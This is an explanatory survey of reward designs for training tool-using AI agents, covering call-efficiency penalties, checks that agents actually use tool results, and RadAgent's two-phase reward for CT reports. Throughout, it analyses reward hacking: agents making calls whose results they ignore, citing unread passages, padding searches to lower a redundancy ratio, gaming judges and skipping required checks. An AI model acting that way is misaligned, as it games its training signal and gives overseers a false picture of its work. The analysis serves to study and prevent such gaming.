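EAPO's difficulty term, d, relaxes the penalty on questions that the agent usually gets wrong. If all 16 trajectories succeed, d is 0, and a right answer with one call more than the minimum keeps only 37% of its reward. If only four succeed, d is 0.75, and the same answer keeps 84%. The term counts every trajectory, with or without tools. Tool-free trajectories affect the penalty mainly through c_min, which drops to zero if any of them succeeds. *AdaTIR* (2026) also relaxes its penalty on questions with a low success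 rate.

Averaged over nine benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B made 18% fewer calls with EAPO than with GRPO and scored 7% higher, at about 58 rather than 54. (The paper's introduction rounds these percentages to 20% and 10%.) About two-thirds of the total gain in score came from a 13.6-point rise on 2WikiMultihopQA and three more AIME problems solved.

The whole reduction in calls came from search, where the average fell from 2.87 to 2.08. On mathematics, it rose from 0.96 to 0.99. The agent averaged 1.01 calls even on GSM8K, where the untrained model could already solve most problems without tools. Tool-free attempts should reveal such unneeded calls. The calls may have persisted because EAPO's training objective leaves out their text, so the penalty affects the decision to call only through the surrounding reasoning.

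The penalty seems to work for search. When Chen and colleagues removed it, searches on HotpotQA rose from 1.99 to 3.49 and the F1 score fell from 54.1 to 51.2. Some of EAPO's accuracy comes from another component, which gives extra weight to words that the model was unsure of in right answers and sure of in wrong ones. In their ablation, Chen and colleagues did not remove the forced tool-free attempts alone, so it is unclear how much those contribute.

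Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AdaTooler-V*, measured the value of tools before training began. They gave each question about an image or video to a 72-billion-parameter model eight times with tools and eight times without. The difference in accuracy is the question's *Tool Benefit Score*, ΔS, and the reward is

R = R_base + 0.6 × ΔS × exp(−2((n − n_max) / n_max)²),

where R_base covers correctness and format, n is the number of calls and n_max is the most allowed. If tools made the larger model less accurate, ΔS is negative and each further call lowers the reward. If they helped, each further call raises it, up to the maximum. An agent that finds the answer after cropping an image once can therefore earn more by cropping it again.

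This reward raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 67.6% to 69.9%, compared with GRPO from the same starting point. Responses also became shorter early in training, which the researchers attribute to fewer unnecessary calls. But the trained model had only 7 billion parameters, so it may need to enlarge a detail that the 72-billion-parameter model can read unaided. The reward would then penalise a useful call.

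### The same attempts under each reward

Two invented trajectories show where these rewards differ. In the first, an agent searches twice on an easy question that it could have answered from memory. All 16 attempts at this question succeed, the most efficient with no searches, and the reference solution uses one. In the second, the agent searches six times on a hard question and answers correctly. Only four of the 16 attempts at this question succeed, the most efficient with four searches, and the reference solution also uses four.

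Each trajectory makes two more searches than the best correct attempt. The table gives both rewards, with a maximum of eight calls except under the hard cap. For the budget, it adds the efficiency term to a reward of 1 for the correct answer. For AdaTooler-V, it sets the benefit score to 0 on the easy question and 0.5 on the hard one.

| Reward | Easy: 2 searches | Easy: none | Hard: 6 searches | Hard: 4 searches |
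|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat charge of 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Hard cap of 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| OTC-PO | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Budget | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| EAPO | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| AdaTooler-V | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.18 |

The flat charge subtracts 0.10 for the two extra searches on either question. OTC-PO and EAPO subtract more on the easy question, where the searches were clearly needless, than on the hard one. The hard cap does not penalise the extra searches on the easy question but fails the agent on the hard one. The budget allows both trajectories. The full reward from *Synthesize and Reward* would favour searching on the easy question, because an agent that answers from memory misses the reference search and loses its coverage score. Only AdaTooler-V rewards six searches more than four.

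Some of these differences matter less because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If some attempts at the easy question search twice and the rest don't search, the flat charge, OTC-PO and EAPO produce identical advantages, even though their penalties are 0.10, 0.13 and 0.86. On the hard question, most attempts fail and get zero or negative reward, so the successful attempt with six searches has a high advantage under every method except the cap. The size of the penalty matters most for questions that the agent can often answer without a tool but answers more reliably with one.

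### What if the fewest calls were a fluke?

OTC-PO and EAPO both treat the fewest calls made in any correct attempt as the number needed, but that attempt may have been a lucky guess. An agent that guesses the answer to a question correctly 5% of the time has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 attempts without tool calls. OTC-PO keeps the minimum throughout training, so one such guess sets the target for that question to zero from then on.

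This does limited harm because the other guesses are wrong and earn nothing. Suppose one search raises the agent's accuracy on this question to 90%. With a target of zero calls and c set to 4, a right answer after one search earns 0.87. Searching then earns 0.9 × 0.87 ≈ 0.78 on average, while guessing earns only 0.05, so the reward still strongly favors searching.

A strong penalty can discourage useful searches when the agent often succeeds without them. Suppose the agent is right 60% of the time from memory and 90% after one search. Under OTC-PO, searching has the higher expected reward, at 0.78 against 0.60. Under EAPO, at least one of two tool-free attempts succeeds in 84% of groups. In those groups, if the other 14 attempts all search once, a right answer after a search earns only about 0.44. Averaged over all groups, the expected reward is about 0.48 for searching and 0.60 for answering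 from memory, so the reward favours answering from memory even though searching raises accuracy by 30 percentage points. A smaller β would prevent this, and Chen and colleagues found that accuracy falls when β is too large. Their overall gains suggest that such cases did not dominate in their experiments, though they could still have affected individual questions.

AdaTooler-V compares success rates, which protects against luck better than relying on the single best attempt. An agent that guesses right 5% of the time would usually score zero in eight unaided runs. But eight runs are still few. If a tool makes no difference and the model is right half the time with or without it, the benefit score has a standard deviation of 0.25, so many useless tools will appear to help or harm.

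### When checking looks like waste

A penalty on extra calls can discourage an agent from checking a fact in a second source. The check looks unnecessary when the first source was right, and the penalty can outweigh the outcome reward gained when the check catches an error. Suppose the agent is right 85% of the time after one search and 95% of the time if it checks. Under OTC-PO, with a minimum of one search, the check reduces the reward for a right answer to 0.866. The average reward with the check is 0.95 × 0.866 ≈ 0.82, less than the 0.85 without it, so training would discourage the check. The budget from *Synthesize and Reward* leaves room for the check, since a task with one reference call has a budget of two.

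People don't seem to consider extra calls wasteful in themselves. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark of how efficiently agents complete tasks, asked annotators to choose between pairs of trajectories. When two trajectories differed only in their tool calls, the votes split evenly between fewer and more. Across all pairs, the annotators did prefer fewer calls, but an extra call counted only about half as much against an agent as an extra turn of conversation with the user. *RideWay* explains this by saying that some extra calls are avoidable, while others check whether a plan is feasible or keep it within the user's constraints; a count of calls includes both kinds without distinguishing them.

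A reward based on a label for each call can leave room for the agent to verify claims. In *Fathom-DeepResearch*, Singh, Singh and Moturi (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter search agent and used GPT-4.1 to label each call. A search counts as new if the agent has not yet searched for the same thing, and redundant if it closely resembles an earlier search. The agent's first query to a web page counts as exploration. Going to a new page to confirm a claim counts as verification the first time, and any further check of that claim is redundant.

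If the answer is right, the agent earns

0.1 × format + max(1 − ρ, 0.5),

where format is 1 for correctly formatted output and ρ is the share of calls that were redundant. A right answer with three redundant calls out of ten earns 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. If the answer is wrong, it earns

0.1 × format + 0.2 × min(1, Δ_S/8) + 0.2 × min(1, Δ_Q/16),

where Δ_S is the number of new searches minus redundant ones, and Δ_Q is the same difference for page queries. A failed attempt with a net five new searches and eight new page queries earns 0.1 + 0.125 + 0.1 = 0.325. The constants ensure that a wrong answer never earns more than a right one. When every attempt at a question fails, OTC-PO gives them all zero and the agent learns nothing, but this reward still favours the attempts that explored more.

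Compared with further training on correctness and format alone, the new reward raised accuracy from 58.2% to 64.8% on FRAMES and from 43.2% to 50.0% on WebWalker, both tests of web research. The average response also grew from 5,500 to 14,500 tokens. The researchers intended this because they wanted an agent that could keep searching productively for more than 20 calls. Their reward therefore reduces repetition but not the total number of calls.

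An agent can also raise this reward by adding new searches that serve no purpose, because they lower ρ, the share of redundant calls. Ten such searches would reduce ρ in the earlier example from 3 in 10 to 3 in 20 and raise the reward from 0.8 to 0.95. The necessity judge that Yang and colleagues used would not reliably prevent this, because it assesses whether the question requires the tool, not whether each search is useful. It would, however, penalize searching on a question that a competent model could answer unaided. Fathom-DeepResearch's labels record only whether a call is new, so its reward does not penalize a first search for something the model already knows.

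## How can a reward detect calls whose results are never used?

A count of tool calls does not show what the agent did with the results. Even if the reply in the cancellation example had mentioned the five working days, the agent might have guessed such a common figure instead of taking it from its refund policy lookup.

A correct outcome doesn't show that an agent used its tool results either. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that had to set a ticket's priority according to the character counts of two files. It ran the counting command on the folder instead of the files, never learned the counts, and chose a priority that happened to be right. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) cites a study of tool-call logs in which search agents did retrieve passages but often answered without reading them.

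An agent can "use" a result in two senses. The result appears in the *written trace* if the agent mentions or cites it, and it has a *causal influence* on the answer if a different result would have changed the answer. A result can appear in the trace without influencing the answer. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) replaced the text that a search tool returned with the single word "content". DeepResearcher, an agent trained with rewards for correct format and right answers, still wrote that it had found the information and moved on to its next check.

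Developers have built rewards on three kinds of test. A judge can read the agent's reasoning to see whether it takes up the result, a judge can inspect the result itself, or a program can alter the result and measure how the model responds. (RadAgent's reward includes a simpler check, a coherence ratio based on the flow of data between calls.)

### Judging whether the agent takes up the result

Long, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Every Tool Call Count*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images with three tools: cropping, image search and text search. Each training question had a *Necessary Tool-Evidence Path*, a list of the steps that the answer depends on. Each step names a goal, a tool and the information to extract. A larger model wrote the paths from the smaller model's early attempts, removing needless steps from successful attempts and adding missing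 steps to failed ones.

During training, a judge model answers two yes-or-no questions about each call. Did the call and the reasoning before it aim at a goal on the path? Did the next piece of reasoning state the information that the path requires? For a path with N steps, the reward is

R_path = (0.7 H_info + 0.3 H_goal − 0.3 M − 0.1 D) / N,

where H_goal is the number of goals the agent aimed at, H_info is the number of required pieces of information it stated, M is the number of calls that match no goal, and D is the number of repeated calls for the same goal. Half of R_path is added to the rewards for a right answer and a valid format.

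Suppose an agent is asked when a game shown in a picture came out on the Nintendo Switch, and the path has one step, a search for the release date. The agent gets a path reward of 1 if it runs this search and writes down the date, 0.3 if it runs the search but ignores the date, and −0.3 if it searches for something unrelated. If the first search fails to find the date, a second one subtracts 0.1 and can add 0.7, so retrying raises the expected reward when the chance of success is above one in seven.

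The table shows what happened when Long and colleagues removed parts of the reward.

| Reward | Accuracy, search tasks | Accuracy, visual tasks | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 59.4% | 83.4% | 1.55 |
| Goals only, without information or repeat terms | 34.6% | 83.4% | 5.36 |
| Right answer and format only | 58.0% | 85.1% | 3.11 |

The agent rewarded only for its goals learned to make well-aimed calls and neglect the results. Late in training, its process reward rose while its answers got worse. On the release-date question, it found the date in its first search and then ran eight more. A run that kept the information term but dropped the deduction for repeats stayed stable, so the information term probably prevented the collapse. The deduction reduced repeats from 13.5% of calls to 1.0%. The comparison with the answer-only reward is less reliable because that model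 trained on about half as many examples.

The reward did not clearly make the agent better at using what it found. In a sample of 300 trajectories per model, a judge labelled 3.8% of the trained agent's calls as returning evidence that went unused, compared with 2.5% for the original model. Each figure represents fewer than 20 calls, so the difference means little, but there is no sign of an improvement. The agent improved more clearly at avoiding repeated calls and at choosing tools, where wrong choices fell from 24.6% of calls to 14.5%.

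Switching the tools off is a better test of whether the results matter. The trained model correctly answered 14.6% of the questions in MMSearch, a search benchmark, without tools and 63.7% with them. On HR-Bench 4K, which asks about details in high-resolution images, tools raised accuracy only from 79.4% to 81.2%. The model made 1.1 calls per question on that benchmark, so most of those calls did not decide whether the answer was right.

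### Inspecting the tool's output

The agent writes the reasoning that an uptake judge reads, so it can learn to write whatever the judge scores highly. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also found in early experiments that judging a model's reasoning and code was brittle and expensive. Its judge is given only the question and what the tool returned.

They first used this approach to audit two earlier agents, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, on V\*, a benchmark of questions about small objects in large images. GPT-4o checked whether any of an agent's crops showed an object mentioned in the question. Only 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's had such a crop. For the rest, the agent had cropped the wrong place and may have answered from the original image or guessed among the options.

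Their training method, Tool-Aware Policy Optimization (TAPO), puts the same kind of inspection into the reward:

R = λ_acc × r_acc + λ_tool × r_tool.

r_acc scores the answer, and r_tool is the judge's average score for the tool outputs. r_tool has a smaller weight, so the reward still depends mostly on correctness. The judge marks down very large crops in which the object is barely visible, since an agent could otherwise score well by returning most of the image every time. On tasks that need no visual search, good tool use adds almost no reward, but misuse such as invalid coordinates reduces it.

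The resulting agent, CodeV, matched DeepEyes in accuracy on V\* and cropped the relevant object more often. The table gives percentages of all questions.

| Agent | V\*: right | V\*: right, with a relevant crop | HR-Bench 8K: right | HR-Bench 8K: right, with a relevant crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 84.8% | 49.7% | 69.1% | 6.7% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6% | 34.1% | 68.5% | 7.6% |
| CodeV | 84.8% | 68.0% | 71.3% | 13.3% |

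Even after this training, fewer than one in five correct answers on HR-Bench 8K came with a relevant crop. These agents were also trained on different data, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. When Hou and colleagues trained the same starting model with a reward for correctness alone, it shifted towards reasoning in text without tools and averaged 67.5% on perception tasks, compared with 69.7% for CodeV.

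In *FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the model inspects its own crops. It sees the question and the crop in a separate prompt, without its earlier reasoning, and decides whether the crop helps. If it does, the agent receives the crop and the verdict. Otherwise, the agent receives only an explanation of what was wrong. The tool reward is the share of calls that ran successfully and helped, and it has a weight of 0.2 in the total reward. An attempt with four calls, of which one crashes and one shows the wrong region, gets a tool reward of 0.5, which adds 0.1 to the total.

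The next table shows how often correct answers came with at least one helpful crop, counting only attempts that produced a crop. A larger model judged whether the crops were helpful. The agents kept every crop, so discarding bad ones could not inflate the figures.

| Version | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithEyes | 86.7% | 76.2% | 53.1% |
| Agent does not see the verdicts | 78.8% | 57.0% | 15.7% |
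| Tool reward ignores helpfulness | 75.5% | 40.8% | 9.8% |
| Neither mechanism | 72.2% | 33.5% | 4.6% |

On HR-Bench 8K, either mechanism alone adds 5 to 11 points, but the two together add 48. The reward encourages the agent to produce helpful crops, and the verdict indicates when a crop has missed, while the agent can still try again.

FaithEyes gives its tool reward whether or not the answer is right, unlike the gated rewards in the previous section. When the reward required a right answer, the share of tool calls that failed to run rose to a peak of about 18%, and the agent then almost stopped calling tools. FaithEyes explains that on questions the agent could not answer, working code received no more reward than broken code.

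Inspecting a tool's result can't detect an agent that crops the right region and then ignores it. Hou and colleagues tested for this on V\* after training by masking every crop, replacing it with noise, substituting a different region or removing it. CodeV's written reasoning changed in 79% to 90% of cases, compared with 3% to 6% for DeepEyes. But CodeV's final answer changed in only 8% to 10% of cases, because it often switched to another line of reasoning and reached the same answer.

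This finding shows why causal influence is hard to measure. If the agent falls back on the original image when a crop is useless, its answer stays the same, even though it might have relied on a good crop. An unchanged answer therefore shows that the agent could do without the crop, but not that it failed to use the crop in the original run.

*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) altered the image crops while keeping the agent's written reasoning fixed. This barely changed the accuracy of DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, whereas adding mistakes to the written reasoning changed it much more. The test may understate the influence of the crops, because the fixed text can already contain what the agent read from them. For example, if the reasoning says that the scarf is red, the agent can still use that information after the picture of the scarf is swapped.

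The same researchers proposed a stricter inspection reward. The agent receives it only if a second model can answer the question correctly from the crops alone, and a further term encourages tight crops. This rules out many decorative crops, but it tests only whether the crops contain enough evidence, so an agent can still receive the reward without relying on that evidence.

### Changing the result

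Ma and colleagues put an intervention into the training reward. They define *tool-call hacking* as earning a high reward through valid tool calls and right answers while the agent's reasoning and actions do not causally depend on what the tools return. One sign they describe is that the agent settles on a narrow, repetitive pattern of calls. The other is that its reasoning or answers stay the same when the tool results change meaningfully. Only the second is direct evidence, since an agent that always uses the same search tool may still use the results.

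The Proof-of-Use method gives each retrieved passage an identifier. After every tool response, the agent must state whether the response was helpful and cite the passages it relied on. Training combines three rewards.

The *citation reward* is +1 for a step if the format is valid, the cited passages exist, and the citations agree with the verdict. Otherwise it is −1. This doesn't verify that the agent used the passages, because an agent can cite a real passage that it ignored.

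The *evidence-sensitive reward* tests the verdict by changing the evidence at one randomly chosen step. If the agent said the response was helpful, the program replaces the cited passages with text on another topic, and the reward is the fall in the model's probability of saying "yes". A fall from 0.90 to 0.20 gives a reward of 0.70, while a fall from 0.90 to 0.85 gives only 0.05. If the agent said the response was unhelpful, the program inserts a passage that looks relevant, and the reward is the rise in the same probability.

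The *answer reward* mixes two scores from a judge model, one for whether the cited evidence supports the answer and one for whether the answer is correct:

R_answer = α × support + (1 − α) × correctness.

The weight α falls as the agent's average correctness rises, so the agent learns mainly to give answers that its evidence supports early in training, and mainly to give correct answers later. The total reward is the average of the three, or −1 if the overall format is invalid.

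Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way and compared it with a version of DeepResearcher that had the same tools. Proof-of-Use answered 67.2% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 61.7% for DeepResearcher, and led by 4 to 11 points on all seven sets of questions. Adding an irrelevant tool lowered Proof-of-Use's score on BioASQ, a biomedical set, from 45.6 to 43.9, while the original DeepResearcher fell from 38.9 to 31.8. Fine-tuning on examples written by GPT-5 gave Proof-of-Use an initial advantage, but that can't explain the whole lead, since the fine-tuned model scored only 45.5% on HotpotQA before reinforcement learning.

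Testing two steps per trajectory instead of one made training steadier and raised final performance, which suggests that the intervention helps. But these results measure accuracy, and there is less evidence about whether the agent uses what its tools return. When the search tool returned only the word "content", the Proof-of-Use agent marked the response as unhelpful and tried another tool. The researchers present this as typical but do not measure how often it happens.

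The larger weakness is that the evidence-sensitive reward measures a change in the verdict, not in the answer, so an agent could learn to recognise whether a passage is on topic, give the appropriate verdict and then answer from memory.

### Measuring the effect on the answer

A more direct test is to compare the model's answers before and after a call. *TACO*, the method for agents that write and run code, has the model answer at both points and bases the call's reward on the difference, so a call earns credit if it turns a wrong answer into a right one. *TACO* acknowledges that this difference also includes the effect of the extra reasoning that follows the result.

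Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, show how much a before-and-after comparison can mislead. On V\*, they measured the model's probability for the right option minus its probability for the strongest wrong one. For DeepEyes, this gap rose by an average of 0.412 after a crop, and by 0.359 when they replaced the crop with one from elsewhere in the image. Most of the rise therefore came from making a call at all, and only 0.053 came from what the crop showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B the rises were 0.200 and 0.001, so nearly all of the effect came from what the crop showed.

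This is the most direct test of influence discussed here because it subtracts the effect of a substitute crop, though it was used to audit models, not to train them. It requires a known right answer. A score near zero can mean that the agent ignored a good crop, cropped the wrong place, or was already sure of the answer. Qwen3-VL-8B made 64% of its calls when the gap was already above 0.95, and those crops had almost no effect. Its other crops raised the gap by 0.55 more than a substitute did.

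Replacing every crop during a run can produce larger effects, but they are harder to interpret. DeepEyes was unaffected, scoring 83.8% on V\* compared with 83.3% normally, while Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 91.1% to 30.4%. Part of that drop came from disruption, because the model often detected that the crops were wrong and kept requesting new ones, and 59% of its runs reached the call limit. Its accuracy stayed well below normal even when it had to answer at the limit, which suggests that it had also lost useful evidence.

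### Can an agent pass without using the result?

| Test in the reward | Main cost | What it can miss | How an agent could pass anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged uptake (Necessary Tool-Evidence Path) | A written path for each question and two verdicts per call | Valid routes that are not on the path | State the required fact, then answer from memory |
| Inspection (CodeV, FaithEyes) | One verdict per tool output | Everything after the result arrives | Crop the right region, then answer from the original image |
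| Intervention (Proof-of-Use) | Altered evidence, a short extra model run and a judge for the answer | Steps it does not sample, and effects on the answer | Recognise relevant passages, then answer from memory |

Inspection probably takes the least compute of the three, especially when the model does its own judging. Each FaithEyes verdict takes about 1,500 tokens, but the agent still used 25% to 54% fewer tokens than CodeV because it made fewer calls and discarded unhelpful crops. The intervention in Proof-of-Use also adds fairly little computation, since the program can reuse most of the original, but the agent has to learn the citation format first.

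An agent that already knows the game's release date could search for it, cite the right page and still answer from memory. All three kinds of reward would treat this as good tool use. This does little harm while the page and the model's memory agree, because the user can still check the answer against the source. If they disagree, for example because the release date has changed, the answer reward in Proof-of-Use would penalize an answer from memory, since the cited page would not support it. Training on questions where the model's memory is often out of date would therefore make these rewards harder to earn without reading the results. The agent might also learn to game the judge.

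An agent also shouldn't always follow what a tool returns. *ToolGate* (2026) examined 309 calls in which a visual tool gave a wrong output and the agent's answer before the call was right. In 43 of them (13.9%), the agent switched to a wrong answer. A reward for influence alone would count those switches as successful tool use. Proof-of-Use carries some of this risk because it gives the agent a higher reward for finding its planted passages helpful, though they need only look relevant and may be false. Rewards for influence therefore still need a term for the right answer, with enough weight that following a bad result doesn't raise the total reward.

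## How does a composite reward curriculum work in a real agent?

Most of the rewards described so far target one fault, such as a needless call or an ignored result. A developer targeting several faults has to combine reward terms and decide how to weight them. Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues (2026), in *RadAgent*, did this for an agent that writes chest CT reports. Their reward has five terms, and the weights change partway through training. They also trained the agent with two simpler schedules, which gives some evidence about what changing the weights achieves.

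### The agent and its checklist

CT-Chat, an open vision-language model, can write a report from a three-dimensional chest scan in one step, but it doesn't record how it reached each finding. RadAgent starts with a draft from CT-Chat and then checks it. At each step, Qwen3-14B, an open language model with 14 billion parameters, chooses which tool to call and what question to send it. The model also keeps a running list of findings, and the final report summarises the last version of that list.

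The agent has ten tools.

| Tool | What it returns |
|---|---|
| Report generator (CT-Chat) | A draft report |
| Questions about the whole scan (CT-Chat) | A short answer |
| Questions about slices (Gemma 3) | A short answer |
| Disease classifier (CT-CLIP) | Probabilities for 18 pathologies |
| Two segmentation tools | Masks that mark organs or fluid |
| Three slice selectors | Two-dimensional slices of the scan |
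| Windowing | An image with the contrast set for lung, bone or soft tissue |

It also has a checklist of nine items: the airways, lungs, pleura, heart, major vessels and mediastinum, diaphragm and upper abdomen, bones, chest wall, and any medical devices. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the list and a radiologist corrected it. The researchers kept it short so that the agent could learn how to check each item during training.

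The prompt requires the final report to mention every item, which makes the checklist a required procedure, like the identity check in the cancellation example. The prompt also instructs the agent to double-check findings with different tools. A flat penalty per tool call would discourage both the checklist and the double-checking.

The researchers trained the agent with GRPO for 150 steps. Each step sampled eight trajectories for each of six scans, so the run covered at most 900 scans and 7,200 trajectories. They used LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights, and stopped training when scores on held-out scans no longer improved.

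### What each term measures

The largest term is report quality. It is the sum of two F1 scores, which compare the agent's report with the radiologist's. An F1 score combines precision, the share of the agent's findings that are right, with recall, the share of the radiologist's findings that the agent reported:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The first score, F1₁₈, uses a text classifier to look for 18 common pathologies in each report. The second, F1_abnorm, uses a language model to list all the abnormal findings in both reports and match them. A finding earns half credit if the agent names the right pathology but gets a detail such as its location wrong.

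Suppose the radiologist reports five abnormal findings and the agent reports four. Two of the agent's findings match fully, one is in the wrong lung and one is false. Precision is 2.5/4 = 0.625, recall is 2.5/5 = 0.5, and F1_abnorm is about 0.56.

Neither score gives credit for correctly reporting that something is normal. Roschewitz and colleagues had tried GREEN, an existing measure of report quality, and found that it gives higher scores to reports that list many normal findings. In one example, a report that omitted both of the patient's abnormalities scored 0.88 because it repeated all the normal findings, while a short report that included one of the abnormalities scored 0.22.

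The other four terms concern the tool calls:

R_success = successful calls / all calls

R_diversity = distinct tools used / tools available

R_coherence = coherent calls / all calls

R_judge = checklist adherence / 5 + sequence coherence / 5

A call is coherent if it produces text for the report or an object that a later call uses. For example, the agent might segment the heart, select a slice from the resulting mask and ask a question about that slice. All three calls are coherent, so the ratio of coherent calls to all calls is 1. If the agent selects the slice but never asks about it, only the segmentation is coherent and the ratio is 1/2.

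A program can compute this *coherence ratio* without a judge model, because it only has to trace which call uses which object. The ratio catches unused calls when the result is a mask or a slice. When the result is text, the call seems to get credit for its output type alone, so it counts as coherent even if the agent reads the answer and ignores it.

R_judge comes from a *sequence judge*, a language model that reads the whole series of tool calls and gives it one score from 1 to 5 for following the checklist and another for coherence. The researchers also meant it to discourage trajectories that are needlessly long or use a lot of computing power. No other term depends on the checklist or directly penalises length.

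### The two phases

For the first 90 steps, the reward is

R_early = R_quality + 0.5 R_diversity + 0.5 R_coherence + 0.1 R_success.

For the remaining 60 steps, it is

R_late = R_quality + 0.2 R_diversity + 0.2 R_coherence + 0.1 R_success + 0.2 R_judge.

The first phase is meant to let the agent explore its tools fairly freely, and the second to hold it to the checklist. Quality can contribute up to 2 points to the reward in either phase. The tool-use terms can add up to 1.1 in the first phase and 0.9 in the second.

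RadAgent earns these terms even when its report is poor, so they can still rank the trajectories when all eight reports on a hard scan are equally bad. By contrast, *X-Ragent* (2026), which describes a chest X-ray agent, multiplies its terms for evidence and tool cost by the accuracy of the answer.

Two invented trajectories show how the change of phase affects the reward. Each produces a report with a quality of 0.7. Trajectory A explores more, making 12 calls with six tools. Eleven calls succeed and nine are coherent, and the judge gives the trajectory 4 for following the checklist and 3 for coherence. Trajectory B makes eight calls with four tools. All eight succeed and are coherent, and the judge gives it 5 for both.

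| Contribution to the reward | A, early | B, early | A, late | B, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Diversity | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.120 | 0.080 |
| Coherence | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.150 | 0.200 |
| Success | 0.092 | 0.100 | 0.092 | 0.100 |
| Judge | none | none | 0.280 | 0.400 |
| Total | 1.467 | 1.500 | 1.342 | 1.480 |

B's lead grows from 0.03 to 0.14, entirely because the researchers added the judge. By itself, lowering the weights on diversity and coherence would have shrunk the lead to 0.02.

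Under GRPO, the size of the lead matters mainly when the quality of the reports also varies. In the earlier example, suppose A places the misplaced finding in the correct lung and B does not. This raises A's abnormality score from 0.56 to 0.67. A then scores higher than B in the first phase (1.58 to 1.50) but lower in the second (1.45 to 1.48). The late reward therefore trades some accuracy for better procedure.

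The first phase also rewards the agent for trying unfamiliar tools, sometimes even when it doesn't use the result. Suppose the agent has made 12 coherent calls, then calls a new tool but never uses the result. The diversity term rises by 0.05, while the coherence term falls by 0.038 because only 12 of 13 calls are now coherent, so the useless call raises the reward by 0.012. In the second phase it would add only 0.005, and the judge would more than cancel that by taking off one mark, which lowers the reward by 0.04.

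### Training without the judge, or with it from the start

Roschewitz and colleagues compared three schedules.

| Schedule | First reward | Later reward | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sequence judge | R_early | R_early | The agent stops following the checklist and makes more incoherent calls |
| Judge from the start | R_late | R_late | Report quality suffers in exchange for better procedure |
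| Two phases | R_early | R_late | The researchers chose this schedule for RadAgent |

They describe the run without the judge as a collapse, but the agent still called tools and wrote reports. It stopped following the checklist, which is an example of *procedural drift*, the gradual loss of adherence to a required procedure during training.

The early reward gives the agent little reason to follow the checklist. A third trajectory, C, does the same as B but skips three items on which the scan is normal. It makes five calls instead of eight, using the same four tools, and every call succeeds and is coherent. Since C misses no abnormality, its quality is also 0.7, and its early reward is 1.500, the same as B's. If the judge gives C 2 for adherence and 5 for coherence, its late reward is 1.360, compared with 1.480 for B.

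Skipping a check can raise the early reward because the tools make mistakes. If a tool wrongly finds a fracture in a normal spine and the agent reports it, precision falls. In the example with four reported findings, one more false finding would reduce F1_abnorm from 0.56 to 0.50. The quality term should preserve checks that often find something CT-Chat has missed, but it gives no reward for a check that correctly finds nothing. The identity check in the cancellation example has the same problem.

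The rise in incoherent calls is harder to explain. The early reward gives the coherence ratio a weight of 0.5, more than twice its weight in the late reward, so training without the judge should have strongly encouraged coherence. The diversity bonus for trying unused tools may have offset this. The judge may also give low scores to sequences that have a high coherence ratio. If the agent asks CT-Chat the same question three times, each call produces text and can count as coherent, but a judge could reasonably consider two of them pointless.

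The researchers think that using the judge from the start lowers report quality because it penalises the varied sequences an agent needs to try early in training. This is plausible because an agent that has not yet learned which tools work well on which findings will produce some untidy trajectories, and low marks from the judge make them less probable before the agent has learned anything from them.

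A judge added too late may not help. If the agent had stopped checking the bones in all eight trajectories by step 90, the judge might have penalized them all equally, which has no effect under GRPO. The two-phase schedule probably worked because some trajectories still followed the checklist when the judge was added.

### Was it the judge?

The comparison doesn't isolate the judge's effect, because three weights change at step 90. The judge's weight rises from 0 to 0.2, while the weights on diversity and coherence both fall from 0.5 to 0.2. The run without the judge therefore kept a large diversity bonus until the end, which could have drawn the agent away from the checklist. In the run with the judge from the start, each new tool added only 0.02 to the reward instead of 0.05, which could have reduced early exploration even if the judge did not penalize it.

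Two more runs would separate these effects. The first would add the judge to R_early from the first step, to test whether the judge harms exploration when the diversity bonus stays large. The second would switch to R_late at step 90 without the judge, to test whether the lower weights alone are enough to preserve the checklist. The worked example suggests they are not, because B and C would still earn the same reward, but this would need to be confirmed in training.

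The researchers compared the agents' adherence and coherence using the judge's marks from 1 to 5, but two of the three agents had trained to raise those marks. Their high marks may therefore partly reflect the judge's preferences rather than better procedure. The reported result that the third agent stopped following the checklist is more convincing, because that agent trained without the judge and had no opportunity to learn its preferences. A radiologist's ratings of a sample of trajectories from each run would have been a useful check.

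Roschewitz and colleagues do not mention repeating any of the three runs. Reinforcement learning results can vary between runs, so a modest difference in report quality could be due to chance. A complete loss of the checklist is less likely to be due to chance, particularly because nothing in the early reward prevents it. The error bars in the main results come from resampling the test scans, so they reflect chance in the choice of scans but not in training.

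Other groups could repeat the comparison if they have enough GPUs. Training used eight, and the tools need several more. RadAgent's trained adapter weights are available with its model card, but according to the card, the tool code has not yet been released.

### Accuracy against CT-Chat and the untrained agent

The researchers tested the trained agent on CT-RATE, the collection of scans used for training, and on RadChestCT, a separate one from Duke University. They scored its reports on the same 18 pathologies that F1₁₈ covers. *Macro-F1* averages the scores for each pathology, so a rare pathology counts as much as a common one. *Micro-F1* pools all the decisions before calculating a single score, which gives common pathologies more influence.

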